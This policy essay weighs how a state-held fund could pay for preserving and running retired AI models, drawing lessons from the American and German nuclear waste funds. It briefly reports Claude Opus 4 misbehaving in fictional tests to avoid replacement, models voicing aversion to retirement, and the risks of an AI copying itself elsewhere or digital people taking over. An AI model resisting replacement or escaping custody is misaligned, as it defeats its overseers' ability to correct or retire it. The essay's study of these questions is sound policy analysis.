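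A stored model file is useless without the model's design, the code that runs it, the software libraries that code relies on, and chips that can execute all of this. Libraries and chips change every few years. The custodian can keep old machines and spare parts, which eventually run out, or rewrite the code for new machines and check that the model still behaves as it did. If rewriting and checking takes two engineers half a year, costs $300,000 and has to happen every five years, it averages $60,000 a year, more than 80 times the cost of the disk space. Models with the same design can share most of this work.

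Running the model costs more again. If it needs a server with eight AI chips, each renting for $3 an hour, then running it around the clock costs

8 chips × $3 × 8,760 hours = $210,240 a year

The cost depends on how much the model runs. A language model computes only when it has something to respond to, so a retired one doesn't need a server to itself day and night. A custodian that ran the model for one hour a week would pay about $1,250 a year. Custodians of spent fuel can't save money this way, because the fuel must be guarded at all times.

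Bostrom and Shulman want companies to store more than the weights, ideally the full state of every running copy when it is shut down. If that is too expensive, companies would keep enough information to reconstruct each state exactly, including the training data, the random numbers used and whatever users typed. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that spending about 0.1% of an AI's running budget on this may be reasonable. In the example, that is $210 a year, nearly enough to store one copy. A popular model runs on thousands of servers, so its budget would be much larger, but it would also produce far more states to save. Saving what users typed would also mean keeping their private conversations indefinitely.

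### What a stored copy preserves

Alexander and Simon compare a suspended AI to a person in dreamless sleep. It feels nothing and loses no future opportunities, and unlike the sleeper, it doesn't age. If they are right, storing the model and being able to run it later is enough to keep the mind in existence.

*Model weight preservation* questions whether saving a model's weights would let a digital mind survive. If someone kept a person's DNA and later used it to create people with the same genes, none of them would be the original person. The essay suggests that saving one copy of a model's weights may be similar, because the mind, if there is one, might belong to a particular piece of hardware or conversation and not to the weights. Weights record a model's psychology, which DNA does not, but the essay argues that an exact psychological double in a distant galaxy wouldn't help anyone survive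 either.

That answer is weaker than it looks, because a stored copy, unlike a distant double, descends from the copies that ran. The essay considers this and allows that, on some views of identity, a stored copy could help the original survive. But the other running copies would still end without successors.

If a mind belongs to the hardware it runs on, preserving it would mean keeping all the machines. The chatbots estimate that this would cost six to eight orders of magnitude more than storing one copy, which implies up to $10 billion a year for a single model. These are rough guesses, but no fund could afford costs near the top of that range. In practice, a state would have to choose the cheaper option of storing a copy and accept that this may not preserve what matters.

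Some minds might not want to be kept. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would forbid reloading a saved copy that had objected. A fund would then need a rule for when to continue upkeep and when to stop it. Such a rule, or a decision that a system was never a mind, is almost the only thing that could give the spending an end date.

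### The perpetual fund

The formula for the German fund included the term c/r, the sum needed to pay a yearly cost c forever from returns alone, at a real net return of r. A fund for digital minds would have no equivalent of a repository that ends the payments, so c/r is the full amount it would need.

| | Cost per year | Fund needed at 1% | Fund needed at 2% | Fund needed at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
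| Three stored copies | $720 | $72,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| Keeping the software working | $60,000 | $6.0 million | $3.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Running on one server all year | $210,000 | $21.0 million | $10.5 million | $7.0 million |
| Office, shared by all models | $1.0 million | $100 million | $50 million | $33 million |

*Calculated from the assumed prices above.*

At a real net return of 2%, paying for 100 years of upkeep takes 86% of the money needed to pay for it for ever, because the distant years cost little in today's money. A state that was sure of earning 2% might as well endow the upkeep permanently.

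Falling prices matter much more. Suppose the fund earns 4% a year while upkeep costs rise by 2%, so r is 2% and the fund needs $10.5 million to run one server. If the cost of computing fell by 20% a year instead, r would be 24% and the fund would need about $0.9 million.

No price can fall by 20% a year forever, and the upkeep also includes wages, which usually rise, and electricity. If the cost fell by 20% a year for ten years and then rose by 2% a year, the fund would need about $1.6 million, nearly half of it for the years after prices had stopped falling. So even a planner who is right about the next decade still has to guess the costs after it.

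Cheaper computing also makes it worth waiting. If the state stored the model for those ten years and only then began to run it, the fund would need less than $0.8 million for running, plus a little for storage. Delay probably adds to Germany's bill, but it saves money here because a stored model costs so little to keep. However, the state might never restart the model, and Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. They would therefore require regular reviews of suspended AIs, perhaps with the government having to justify each extension, and an agent to represent each system while it was switched off. The reviews would need staff and would probably cost far more than the storage.

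Running more copies raises the sum. If ten copies run instead of one, c is ten times as large. If the number of copies grows every year, the growth rate is subtracted from r. With r at 2%, growth of 1% a year doubles the fund that is needed, and with growth of 2% no fund is large enough. Cheaper computing only postpones this. If the cost of running each copy falls by 20% a year and the number of copies rises by 30%, the total bill grows by 4% a year, as fast as the money does.

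Growth that fast is quite possible for software. *Digital Minds*, an essay on research priorities, warns that if companies had an incentive to build conscious systems, their numbers could explode because software is easy to copy. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) discusses mass-produced minds with stronger claims to resources than any human has. Their later *Propositions* concludes that a universal safety net would require regulating reproduction in the short run, not only in the distant future. A fund that supported every copy would have the same problem, because anyone who could copy a file could add to its costs. It could promise perpetual upkeep only to a fixed list of minds, or to a number that grew more slowly than the fund's real net rate of return.

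### Why the money might not stay with the maker

The most concrete promise so far came from a company, Anthropic. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) promises to preserve the weights of every model the company has released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

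Anthropic's promise to keep the weights lasts for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". That could be a long time if the company prospers, but the obligation has no end. Anthropic made no arrangement for what happens to the weights if it closes, and its public pledge is not a contract that someone could sue to enforce. A liquidator might sell the weights to pay creditors, and a buyer of the company might not feel bound by the pledge.

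Keeping models running is a bigger commitment, and Anthropic has mostly avoided it. Anthropic says it has to retire old models because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but still offers to paying customers. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it also agreed to publish weekly essays by the model for at least three months, after the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic made no commitment to do the same for later models.

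Campaigners object to retiring a model even when the company keeps its weights. Tessera and Janus (2025) argue in *On Deprecations* that withdrawing a model is at least partly irreversible and closes off options too early, while much about these systems is uncertain. Starlight (2026), writing on behalf of their organisation, Anima Labs, presents evidence in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that many older models are averse to being retired. Newer models are less averse, which she suspects is a sign of unhealthy adaptation. What a model says about its own retirement depends heavily on its training and on how the interviewer asks, so neither pattern settles whether it has interests.

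A company's interest in an old model is commercial, and it fades as customers move to newer ones. Like a closed reactor, a retired model no longer brings in income but still has costs. Someone therefore has to set money aside while the model is still earning, and put it where the company's creditors and later owners can't reach it.

A private foundation could do that, and Anima Labs has publicly offered to help set one up to preserve retired models. The state's advantages over a foundation are that it can make every company contribute and is likely to outlast the companies. It could also audit them in the meantime. Standard cryptographic methods let a company prove that it still holds a particular file without showing the file, though an auditor would first have to confirm that the file is the real model.

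The state's disadvantage is that it may want the models for itself. A powerful system in storage could interest an army or an intelligence service, and if a government holds both the model and the money for its upkeep, nobody can stop it from using them as it likes.

Whoever holds the weights also has to decide what to do with a dangerous model. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström imagines a company discovering that a model it has already released can help build biological weapons. Keeping the weights could then be reckless, because outsiders might steal them or the AI might copy itself elsewhere. He concludes that the company should break its promise to preserve the weights, and that it shouldn't have made the promise at all. A promise with a safety exception would answer most of this objection and be more believable than an absolute one. A state could probably guard a dangerous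 model better than a bankrupt company, but deleting it would still be safer.

### What people have proposed

Nobody appears to have proposed a state-held fund for the upkeep of digital minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that almost nobody has worked out what legal protections for digital people would look like, and funding those protections is a further step.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving copies of early AI systems so that they can receive benefits later, once the need for intense safety measures has passed. They think that misaligned systems may be owed compensation for the restrictions placed on them, and well-behaved ones for the good they do. Society would in effect be paying a debt decades after incurring it, but they name no fund for this, and in 2023 they considered calls for government regulation premature. Forethought's *Project Ideas* takes up their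 0.1% suggestion and says it could feasibly be turned into a detailed proposal for AI companies.

Alexander and Simon come closest to proposing a public budget. They see precedents for requiring the government to commit resources every year to finding a way to return suspended AIs to society, and they suggest that a specialised agency might run the system. Yearly funding would leave the AIs dependent on annual decisions, and the record of the Nuclear Waste Fund is not encouraging. Their proposal also covers only systems that qualify as persons and that the state has switched off for safety, which would exclude most retired models.

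Moosbrugger and colleagues describe another possibility, an "AI Development Trust" that would let AI systems benefit from assets under existing trust law. A trust separates the money from the company, but a trustee usually answers to beneficiaries who can go to court, and no AI system can do that today.

The best-known plan for a state-held AI fund is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026 to create an American sovereign wealth fund. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders’ New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year* valued the fund at roughly $7 trillion, based on what the leading AI companies are worth. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill is meant to let all Americans share in the value that AI creates. The bill shows that a legislator can imagine the state holding a large stake in AI on behalf of others, but AI systems would be the source of the money and not its beneficiaries.

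Voters may see little reason to change that. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, includes the view that humans are unlikely to grant AI systems costly welfare rights unless humans benefit too. Supporters usually cite safety as the benefit. Alexander and Simon argue that an AI that trusts a legal guarantee of preservation has less to lose from being switched off and so less reason to resist. There is some support for this in Anthropic's tests that used fictional scenarios, in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes misbehaved to avoid replacement when it had no other option. But the guarantee works only if the AI believes that the state will keep its promise and that a stored copy counts as survival.

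## What each fund implies for a state-held fund for digital minds

A promise to preserve a digital mind depends on the state's willingness to keep paying for it. The United States and Germany have both taken money to look after nuclear waste for longer than any company is likely to last, so their funds are evidence of how well states keep such promises. Nobody appears to have published work applying that evidence to digital minds. The facts about nuclear waste are documented, but the implications drawn from them for digital minds are all inferences.

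### The American argument

1. When legislators must release a fund's money every year, the money can lie unspent while the service that people paid for is long overdue.
2. A digital mind's upkeep would depend on the same yearly consent if a state set up its fund in the same way.
3. Upkeep has to continue without a break, so late money can be as bad as no money.
4. A balance credited to the fund is therefore no assurance that anyone will look after the mind.

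The Nuclear Waste Fund supports the claim about unspent money. It holds more than $51 billion, and Congress releases about $12 million a year, although the deadline for collecting the fuel passed in 1998.

Nevada's opposition to Yucca Mountain explains why Congress stopped paying, but the yearly vote made stopping very easy. Washington and South Carolina, which store much of the military's waste, were among those who won the 2013 court order to resume the licence review, according to the memo on Hill Heat. The review still stalled two years later because Congress provided no money to finish it.

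One fund in one country shows what can happen but not how often, and other countries mostly don't release such money year by year. The argument therefore counts against yearly release, not against all state-held funds.

The claim that digital minds would face the same problem is an inference, and one objection is that their upkeep would cost too little to fight over. Part of the $12 million pays to guard Yucca Mountain and keep its old licensing and data management system working (Department of Energy, 2025). Congress has thus paid for years, with little dispute, to maintain a computer system for a project that nobody is pursuing, and storing a retired AI model would cost far less.

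However, the department spends that money on duties that others can hold it to, such as administering the utilities' contracts, meeting environmental requirements and producing an audit. A retired model would have no contract or regulator, and a small budget item that nobody defends can easily be dropped, even if it was easy to approve. Running a mind costs more than storing one. At the prices assumed earlier, running a thousand minds, each on its own server, would cost about $210 million a year, enough for a budget committee to notice.

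Late payments would matter less if someone compensated for the delay, as the government compensated American utilities. But the utilities received damages because they had contracts and could sue. They had paid the fees and were also guarding the fuel, so the damages helped pay for its custody. In a fund for digital minds, the payers and the custodians would be different parties, so compensating the payers would not by itself pay for custody.

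| | United States | Germany | Fund for digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays in | Utilities | Reactor operators | AI companies |
| Who does the work | Utilities, at the reactor sites | BGZ, owned by the state | The state |
| Who suffers if the work stops | Neighbours and later generations | Neighbours and later generations | The mind |
| Who holds a contract | Utilities, for disposal | Operators, against further bills | AI companies, while they exist |

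*The last column is an inference. Sources: Hill Heat, Bundestag.*

Suppose an AI company hands a model over to the state and pays the state to preserve it, and ten years later the state stops preserving it. The company has no storage costs to claim, because it no longer stores anything. At most it could ask for its money back, and if a court agreed, the state would be paying the company for a loss that the mind had suffered. If the company had gone bankrupt, the claim would belong to its creditors.

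The end of the American fee followed the same pattern. The D.C. Circuit stopped the fee to be fair to those paying it, but the ruling did nothing for people living near the casks. If a court ended AI companies' contributions because the state was neglecting the minds in its care, the companies would save money, while the minds would still be neglected and their fund would be smaller.

Withholding payment hasn't worked in this case, even if it is the only way for payers to put pressure on a government. The government has gone without the fee for 12 years and still has no lawful plan for disposal.

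Payers also have a voice in Congress. At the September 2026 hearing on spent fuel, the witnesses from outside the Department of Energy represented owners of closed plants, the nuclear industry, state utility regulators and a coalition on waste strategy. If groups this well organised have not got the fuel moved since 1998, a retired AI model with a few sympathisers would probably do worse.

The law protects the American fund's balance from other uses, which gives it some value, and a fund for digital minds might get the same protection. That would keep the money from being diverted but would not prevent delay, and whether delay is harmful depends on whether the mind is stored or running.

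### The German argument

1. Money that a company has paid to a separate foundation is out of reach of the company's creditors if it fails.
2. The foundation can pay bills without waiting for a yearly vote.
3. A surcharge on top of the expected cost covers some of the bills that turn out higher.
4. A lump sum with a surcharge, paid to such a foundation, therefore gives a digital mind better assurance than a company's pledge or a balance at the Treasury.

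None of the German operators has gone bankrupt since 2017, so the protection against insolvency is untested. Legally, though, KENFO owns its investments, and the operators have no claim on them.

Other people may still take money set aside for digital minds. The German parliament could redirect KENFO's money by passing an ordinary law, though it would have to do so in public. Courts can also reduce a private gift. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), a paper that discusses leaving property to an AI, gives the example of Leona Helmsley, who cut relatives out of her will and tried to leave $12 million to her dog. A judge reduced the dog's share to $2 million.

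The dog Trouble still lived in luxury after the judge's cut, so the judge arguably got it right, but a similar cut could ruin a digital mind. At the assumed prices and a real net return of 2%, an endowment of $10.5 million would pay to run one model on one server forever. If a judge cut a $12 million endowment to $2 million, the money would run out in about 11 years. A judge can tell roughly how much is too much for a dog because its needs end with its life, but for a mind with no natural lifespan, the answer depends on a forecast of investment returns.

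KENFO paid on time in 2025 without a yearly vote, but it only reimburses the federal government for costs already incurred. This hardly matters for nuclear waste, since BGZ has to guard the casks regardless of who pays. But a state that lost interest in digital minds could stop looking after them. It would then have no costs to submit, and the balance of a similar fund for digital minds would grow unspent, much as the American nuclear waste fund's has.

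A separate foundation could still be useful, because the fault is in the reimbursement rule. A foundation with its own duty to keep the minds could hire a custodian directly and pay it in advance.

A harder objection is that the surcharge capped what the operators would ever pay, and the cost estimate behind it may have been too low from the start. *A Scenario-Based Assessment of the German Nuclear Waste Fund* (Awawda and Wimmers, 2024) cites an estimate that the planners understated the cost of interim storage by €150 million to €420 million a year. At the planners' own rates for returns and cost growth, the €6.2 billion surcharge would cover an error of that size for 16 to 53 years. Storage alone could therefore use up the surcharge, leaving nothing for overruns on the repository.

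Germany had decades of experience with casks when it set that price. A price for keeping digital minds would rest on guesses about hardware, software and wages, so a cap would shift even more risk to the state.

The arrangement does not need the cap, however. According to Awawda and Wimmers, Switzerland also keeps its money in a separate fund, but it reassesses costs and fees every five years. The plant operators supply estimates, their association turns these into a cost study, and the fees change once the authorities approve it. The Swiss state pays only after the fund is empty and every nuclear operator has gone bankrupt. AI companies could make a similar payment up front and remain liable for later corrections. If a company disappeared before the next review, it would escape later corrections, but the state would still have its first payment.

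### Why a lump sum suits reactors better than minds

Germany could charge a lump sum because it knew how much waste there would be, though its planners may have misjudged what that waste would cost. The Bundestag had set an end date for nuclear power, so it could list every reactor in the Act with the amount due for it.

Nobody could draw up such a list for digital minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) combines separate yearly estimates for different uses. One category is "simulants", minds that live out complex lives in simulated worlds for entertainment, art or research. They are highly speculative because they serve no obvious need, but according to the paper they could become the largest group. If a company could settle its whole obligation with one payment in 2027, it could create a million simulants in 2030 without paying any more.

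This favours a charge for each mind, which would also give companies a reason not to create minds that nobody plans to look after. However, experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* point out that it may be hard to say what counts as a distinct digital mind when many instances of the same program run in parallel. A company charged per mind would have an incentive to argue that a million conversations with its program involved only one mind.

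The American fee avoided a similar problem because Congress charged for each kilowatt-hour sold, which a meter records, as a rough measure of how much waste the reactor produced. A state could likewise charge for computing time, or for each model a company releases, without deciding how many minds were involved.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model for two years, each on a server that rents for $24 an hour, at a total cost of about $420 million. At a real net return of 2%, an endowment of about $3.0 million, or 0.7% of that cost, would maintain three stored copies and working software. Keeping one copy running forever would take another $10.5 million, bringing the total to 3.2%. Keeping all 1,000 copies running forever would take $10.5 billion, or 25 times what the company spent on running them. A modest charge on computing could therefore pay to preserve every model and run one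 copy of each, but no plausible charge could keep every copy running.

A charge on computing would also fall on systems that have no mind. The best answer to this fair complaint is to keep the rate low and charge only the kinds of system that experts consider serious candidates for having one. The charge would be harder to collect from people who run openly published models on their own machines. Congress enforced the American fee by denying reactor licences to operators without a contract, but a person who downloads a model may not need a licence.

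The United States collected its fee while the industry was earning, and this worked well for 31 years. The fee failed because of how the government held the money and planned the disposal service. A state could therefore collect money continuously, as the United States did, and hold it in a separate foundation, as Germany does.

### If the service starts 28 years late

A state might take companies' money to look after their retired models and then be 28 years late in starting, as the American government is with spent fuel. The effect of the delay would depend on what was waiting for custody.

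Spent fuel can stay in storage when disposal is delayed, because dry casks need no power to stay cool and utilities had to keep guarding theirs. But one option for the delayed German repository would keep using the present storage sites for 65 to 100 years, far beyond their licences. Awawda and Wimmers describe the casks' reliability over such periods as uncertain.

Stored data can also survive a long delay if someone maintains the copies. Suppose each of three copies has a 5% chance of failing in any year. If a custodian checks every year and replaces whatever has failed, the model is lost only if all three copies fail in the same year, which has about a 0.35% chance of happening within 28 years. If nobody checks, each copy has a 24% chance of lasting 28 years, and the chance of losing all three is 44%. These failure rates are only illustrative, but in this example yearly checks and replacements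 reduce the risk of loss about a hundredfold. Paying for the storage and keeping the software working for 28 years would take about $1.3 million today at a real net return of 2%, nearly all of it for the software.

A running mind can't wait out a funding delay, because its hardware needs electricity every hour. If the custodian saves its state before the hardware shuts down, the stored data can survive the delay like any other stored model. If nobody saves it, the copy is lost on the first day, and later payments can't restore it.

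Engineers would need money already available to save the states of running minds before a lapse in funding shut them down. Congress has several times passed spending bills so late that federal agencies closed for days or weeks, and even a gap that short would be enough to lose minds whose states had not been saved. Delay would be less serious for saved minds, and a critic might say that even 28 years switched off would do them no harm. Alexander and Simon liken suspension to dreamless sleep, and according to the experts in *Futures with Digital Minds*, some digital minds may not care about being switched off.

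Bridging the gap with a reserve would be expensive, since running one server for 28 years takes about $4.5 million at 2%, or 43% of the cost of running it forever. A state that expected long delays would do better to promise storage and treat running as a later addition.

The German handover avoided such a gap. The operators kept their stores until the state-owned company took over, and the Act let that company hire the old operator to run a store for a few more years. Operators also had to hand over documentation with their waste. Both rules would suit digital minds. An AI company could keep its models running until the state had shown that it could run them, and hand over the code, training records and instructions needed to use the weights. The documents would cost little and might be the only way to revive a model after decades of neglect.

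Plans should allow for a delay longer than 28 years. In May 2024 the Department of Energy gave initial approval to a federal store for spent fuel that, if built, would open by 2046, according to the American Nuclear Society. That would be 48 years after the deadline. With no maintenance for 48 years, the chance of losing all three copies in the example rises to 77%.

### If the money runs short

When money for nuclear waste runs out, the state pays, because abandoning the waste would endanger people. Britain, for example, paid £10 billion into its Nuclear Liabilities Fund. Awawda and Wimmers report that the fund began with £228 million in 1996 and gained another £2.6 billion by 2007, but its investments did badly for years.

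A state could end its obligation to a digital mind by deleting a file. Deletion costs almost nothing, saves money at once and does not endanger the public. The danger of spent fuel gives a state a reason to keep paying for its custody, but if a digital mind is dangerous, deleting it may look like the responsible choice.

Germany may have charged its operators too little, but the waste will still be looked after at taxpayers' expense. If a fund for digital minds charged too little, there might be nobody but the minds themselves to make up the difference. Such a fund therefore needs a larger safety margin than KENFO, even though its bills are much smaller.

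Ten models, each with its own design and running continuously on one server, would need about $3.7 million a year at the assumed prices, including $1 million for a shared office. A fund that expects a real net return of 2% needs $185 million to cover this. If it holds exactly that amount and then earns only 1%, its returns will cover half the annual cost.

If the fund keeps spending as before, its money runs out after about 70 years. It can then no longer run or store the minds, and all ten are lost. If it spends only its returns, it has about $1.85 million a year. Storage, software and the office take $1.6 million, and the remaining $0.25 million pays to run each model for just under three hours a day. All ten minds survive indefinitely, though they are switched off most of the time.

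Managers who think only about their own term would probably choose the 70 years, because no cuts would be needed until after they retire, so the minds would have to rely on a rule made in advance.

One could object that states keep many things without being forced to. National archives preserve papers that few people read, and museums look after objects that earn nothing. Stored models might survive in the same way, because they are cheap to keep and people are curious about them. This is a reason for hope about storage, but much less so about keeping minds running, since archives have modest budgets and don't promise to provide companionship.

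### Who may release the money, and who may sue

Legislators should decide once, by a permanent law, what the fund pays for. After that, a foundation should pay custodians directly, without a yearly vote and without waiting for the state to spend its own money first. The German Act has useful rules on planning. Three months before each year begins, the government must tell KENFO what work it plans for the next three years and the expected cost. KENFO plans one, five and ten years ahead. Every three years it also updates its scenarios for the whole period and calculates whether its money is adequate.

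In Germany, the ministries that approve those plans also hold 12 of the 23 seats on the board. That is tolerable for nuclear waste, but a government might want to use the models in its custody, or get rid of them, so it should not have a majority on the board of their fund. The drawback is that nobody who answers to voters would check each year's spending. Outside audits and a published limit on the cost of each model could replace some of that control.

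Someone must also be able to take the state to court on a mind's behalf. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a case for giving digital people rights to hold property, sign contracts and bring tort claims (claims for damages) against humans. A mind with these rights could enforce its own upkeep. The paper also warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over by giving them more legitimate power.

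A human guardian with a duty to sue would avoid most of that risk. The guardian also wouldn't need to wait for a complaint, which matters because companies may have strong incentives to train digital minds not to claim rights or experiences, as *Futures with Digital Minds* notes. But a guardian who owed the job to the government might not sue it, so a court or some other independent body should appoint the guardian, and the fund should pay for the lawyers.

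The American cases also suggest that courts should direct damages to the mind's upkeep and not to the company that paid for it. If a court suspends the companies' contributions because the state hasn't met its obligations, the companies should pay into a locked account until the state complies. The Blue Ribbon Commission proposed trust accounts of this kind for part of the American fee. Companies would get nothing back for the state's failure, and they could reasonably object that they were paying for a service that didn't exist, but the mind would still need upkeep.

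A favorable court order is not enough without money. Washington and South Carolina won one in 2013, but the work they wanted still stopped two years later.

### Who covers a shortfall, and what nobody may cut

Each company should cover its own shortfall first, through a review every five years like the Swiss one. The levy on AI companies still in business should come next, and the state after that. Careful companies would then pay some of the bills of failed ones, which is unfair, but otherwise a mind's survival would depend on whether its maker stays in business.

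The state's guarantee has to be written into law, because no physical danger would force the state to pay. A founder should also let the fund borrow and receive state money, both of which Germany barred KENFO from doing. Those rules work in Germany because the state has to look after the waste whatever happens to KENFO. In a fund for digital minds, they would turn a temporary shortage of money into a permanent loss.

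The law should also specify what managers must protect when money is short. This should include at least the weights, the code and documents needed to run them, the latest saved state of each running copy, and the staff who maintain these things. Managers should reduce running time before they cut any of these.

Such a minimum would raise the amount the fund must hold. In the example of ten models, storage, software and the office cost $1.6 million a year. Covering that at a cautious return of 1% takes $161 million, and covering continuous running at the expected 2% takes another $105 million. The total is $266 million, about 43% more than the $185 million fund. Germany's surcharge was 35%, so a margin of this size is not extreme. The legal minimum would also bind a judge who thought the endowment too generous, as in the Helmsley case.

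A rule never to end custody would still need two exceptions. A mind might clearly ask not to be kept, and a stored model might be too dangerous to keep anywhere. The fund's managers should not decide either question, because they would gain from ending an obligation.

For the same reason, whatever is left of a mind's endowment when it dies should go to the upkeep of the other minds, not to the state. The German government will inherit what is left in KENFO, but that is harmless because it must first finish disposing of the waste. A state that inherited a dead mind's endowment would profit from deciding that the mind had never been one, and the company would have the same incentive if the money were returned to it. If experts conclude that there were never any minds at all, parliament can decide what to do with the whole sum.

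### Why a state should still hold the fund

The three Yankee companies in New England seem to show that a state need not hold the fund. They have kept their fuel safe for decades and paid for it from their own trust funds while the government argued about damages. A private trust for each AI company might work as well as a state-held fund.

But the Yankee trusts depended on the state at every stage, from the federal law that required them to the courts that made the government repay the cost of storage. American trusts of this kind also don't work well everywhere. Awawda and Wimmers say the cost estimates behind the funds for dismantling reactors are too low, and it is unclear who would pay if a fund fell short.

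A private foundation for digital minds would start with less money than a state-held fund because it couldn't make companies contribute, and the companies most likely to abandon a model are probably the least likely to volunteer. It also couldn't create a guardian to sue when a custodian neglects its duty.

Both nuclear records also offer some support for state custody. The American government broke its contracts but has paid for the breach, in good budget years and bad. Neither country has spent its fund on something else or abandoned its spent fuel. These achievements are modest, but they exceed what a company offers when it promises to keep a model only for as long as the company lasts. The inference to digital minds is weak on one point, since dangerous waste and powerful companies put pressure on both governments. For digital minds, the legal guarantee, the guardian and the protected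 minimum would have to supply that pressure.

A state that held both the models and the money could also exploit them. To limit this risk, a foundation could hold the money and an archive could hold the encrypted models. The key could be split between the archive, the guardian and a court so that none of them could run a model alone. An army could still seize everything in an emergency, but it would have to do so openly, against the objections of several institutions.

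If a legislature refuses to give up its yearly vote, it should not take custody of the models. It would do better to require each company to set up its own trust, as American law required of the Yankee companies, and to give the guardian the right to enforce it. This would lose the pooling of risk and some of the permanence, but a custodian could at least spend the money.
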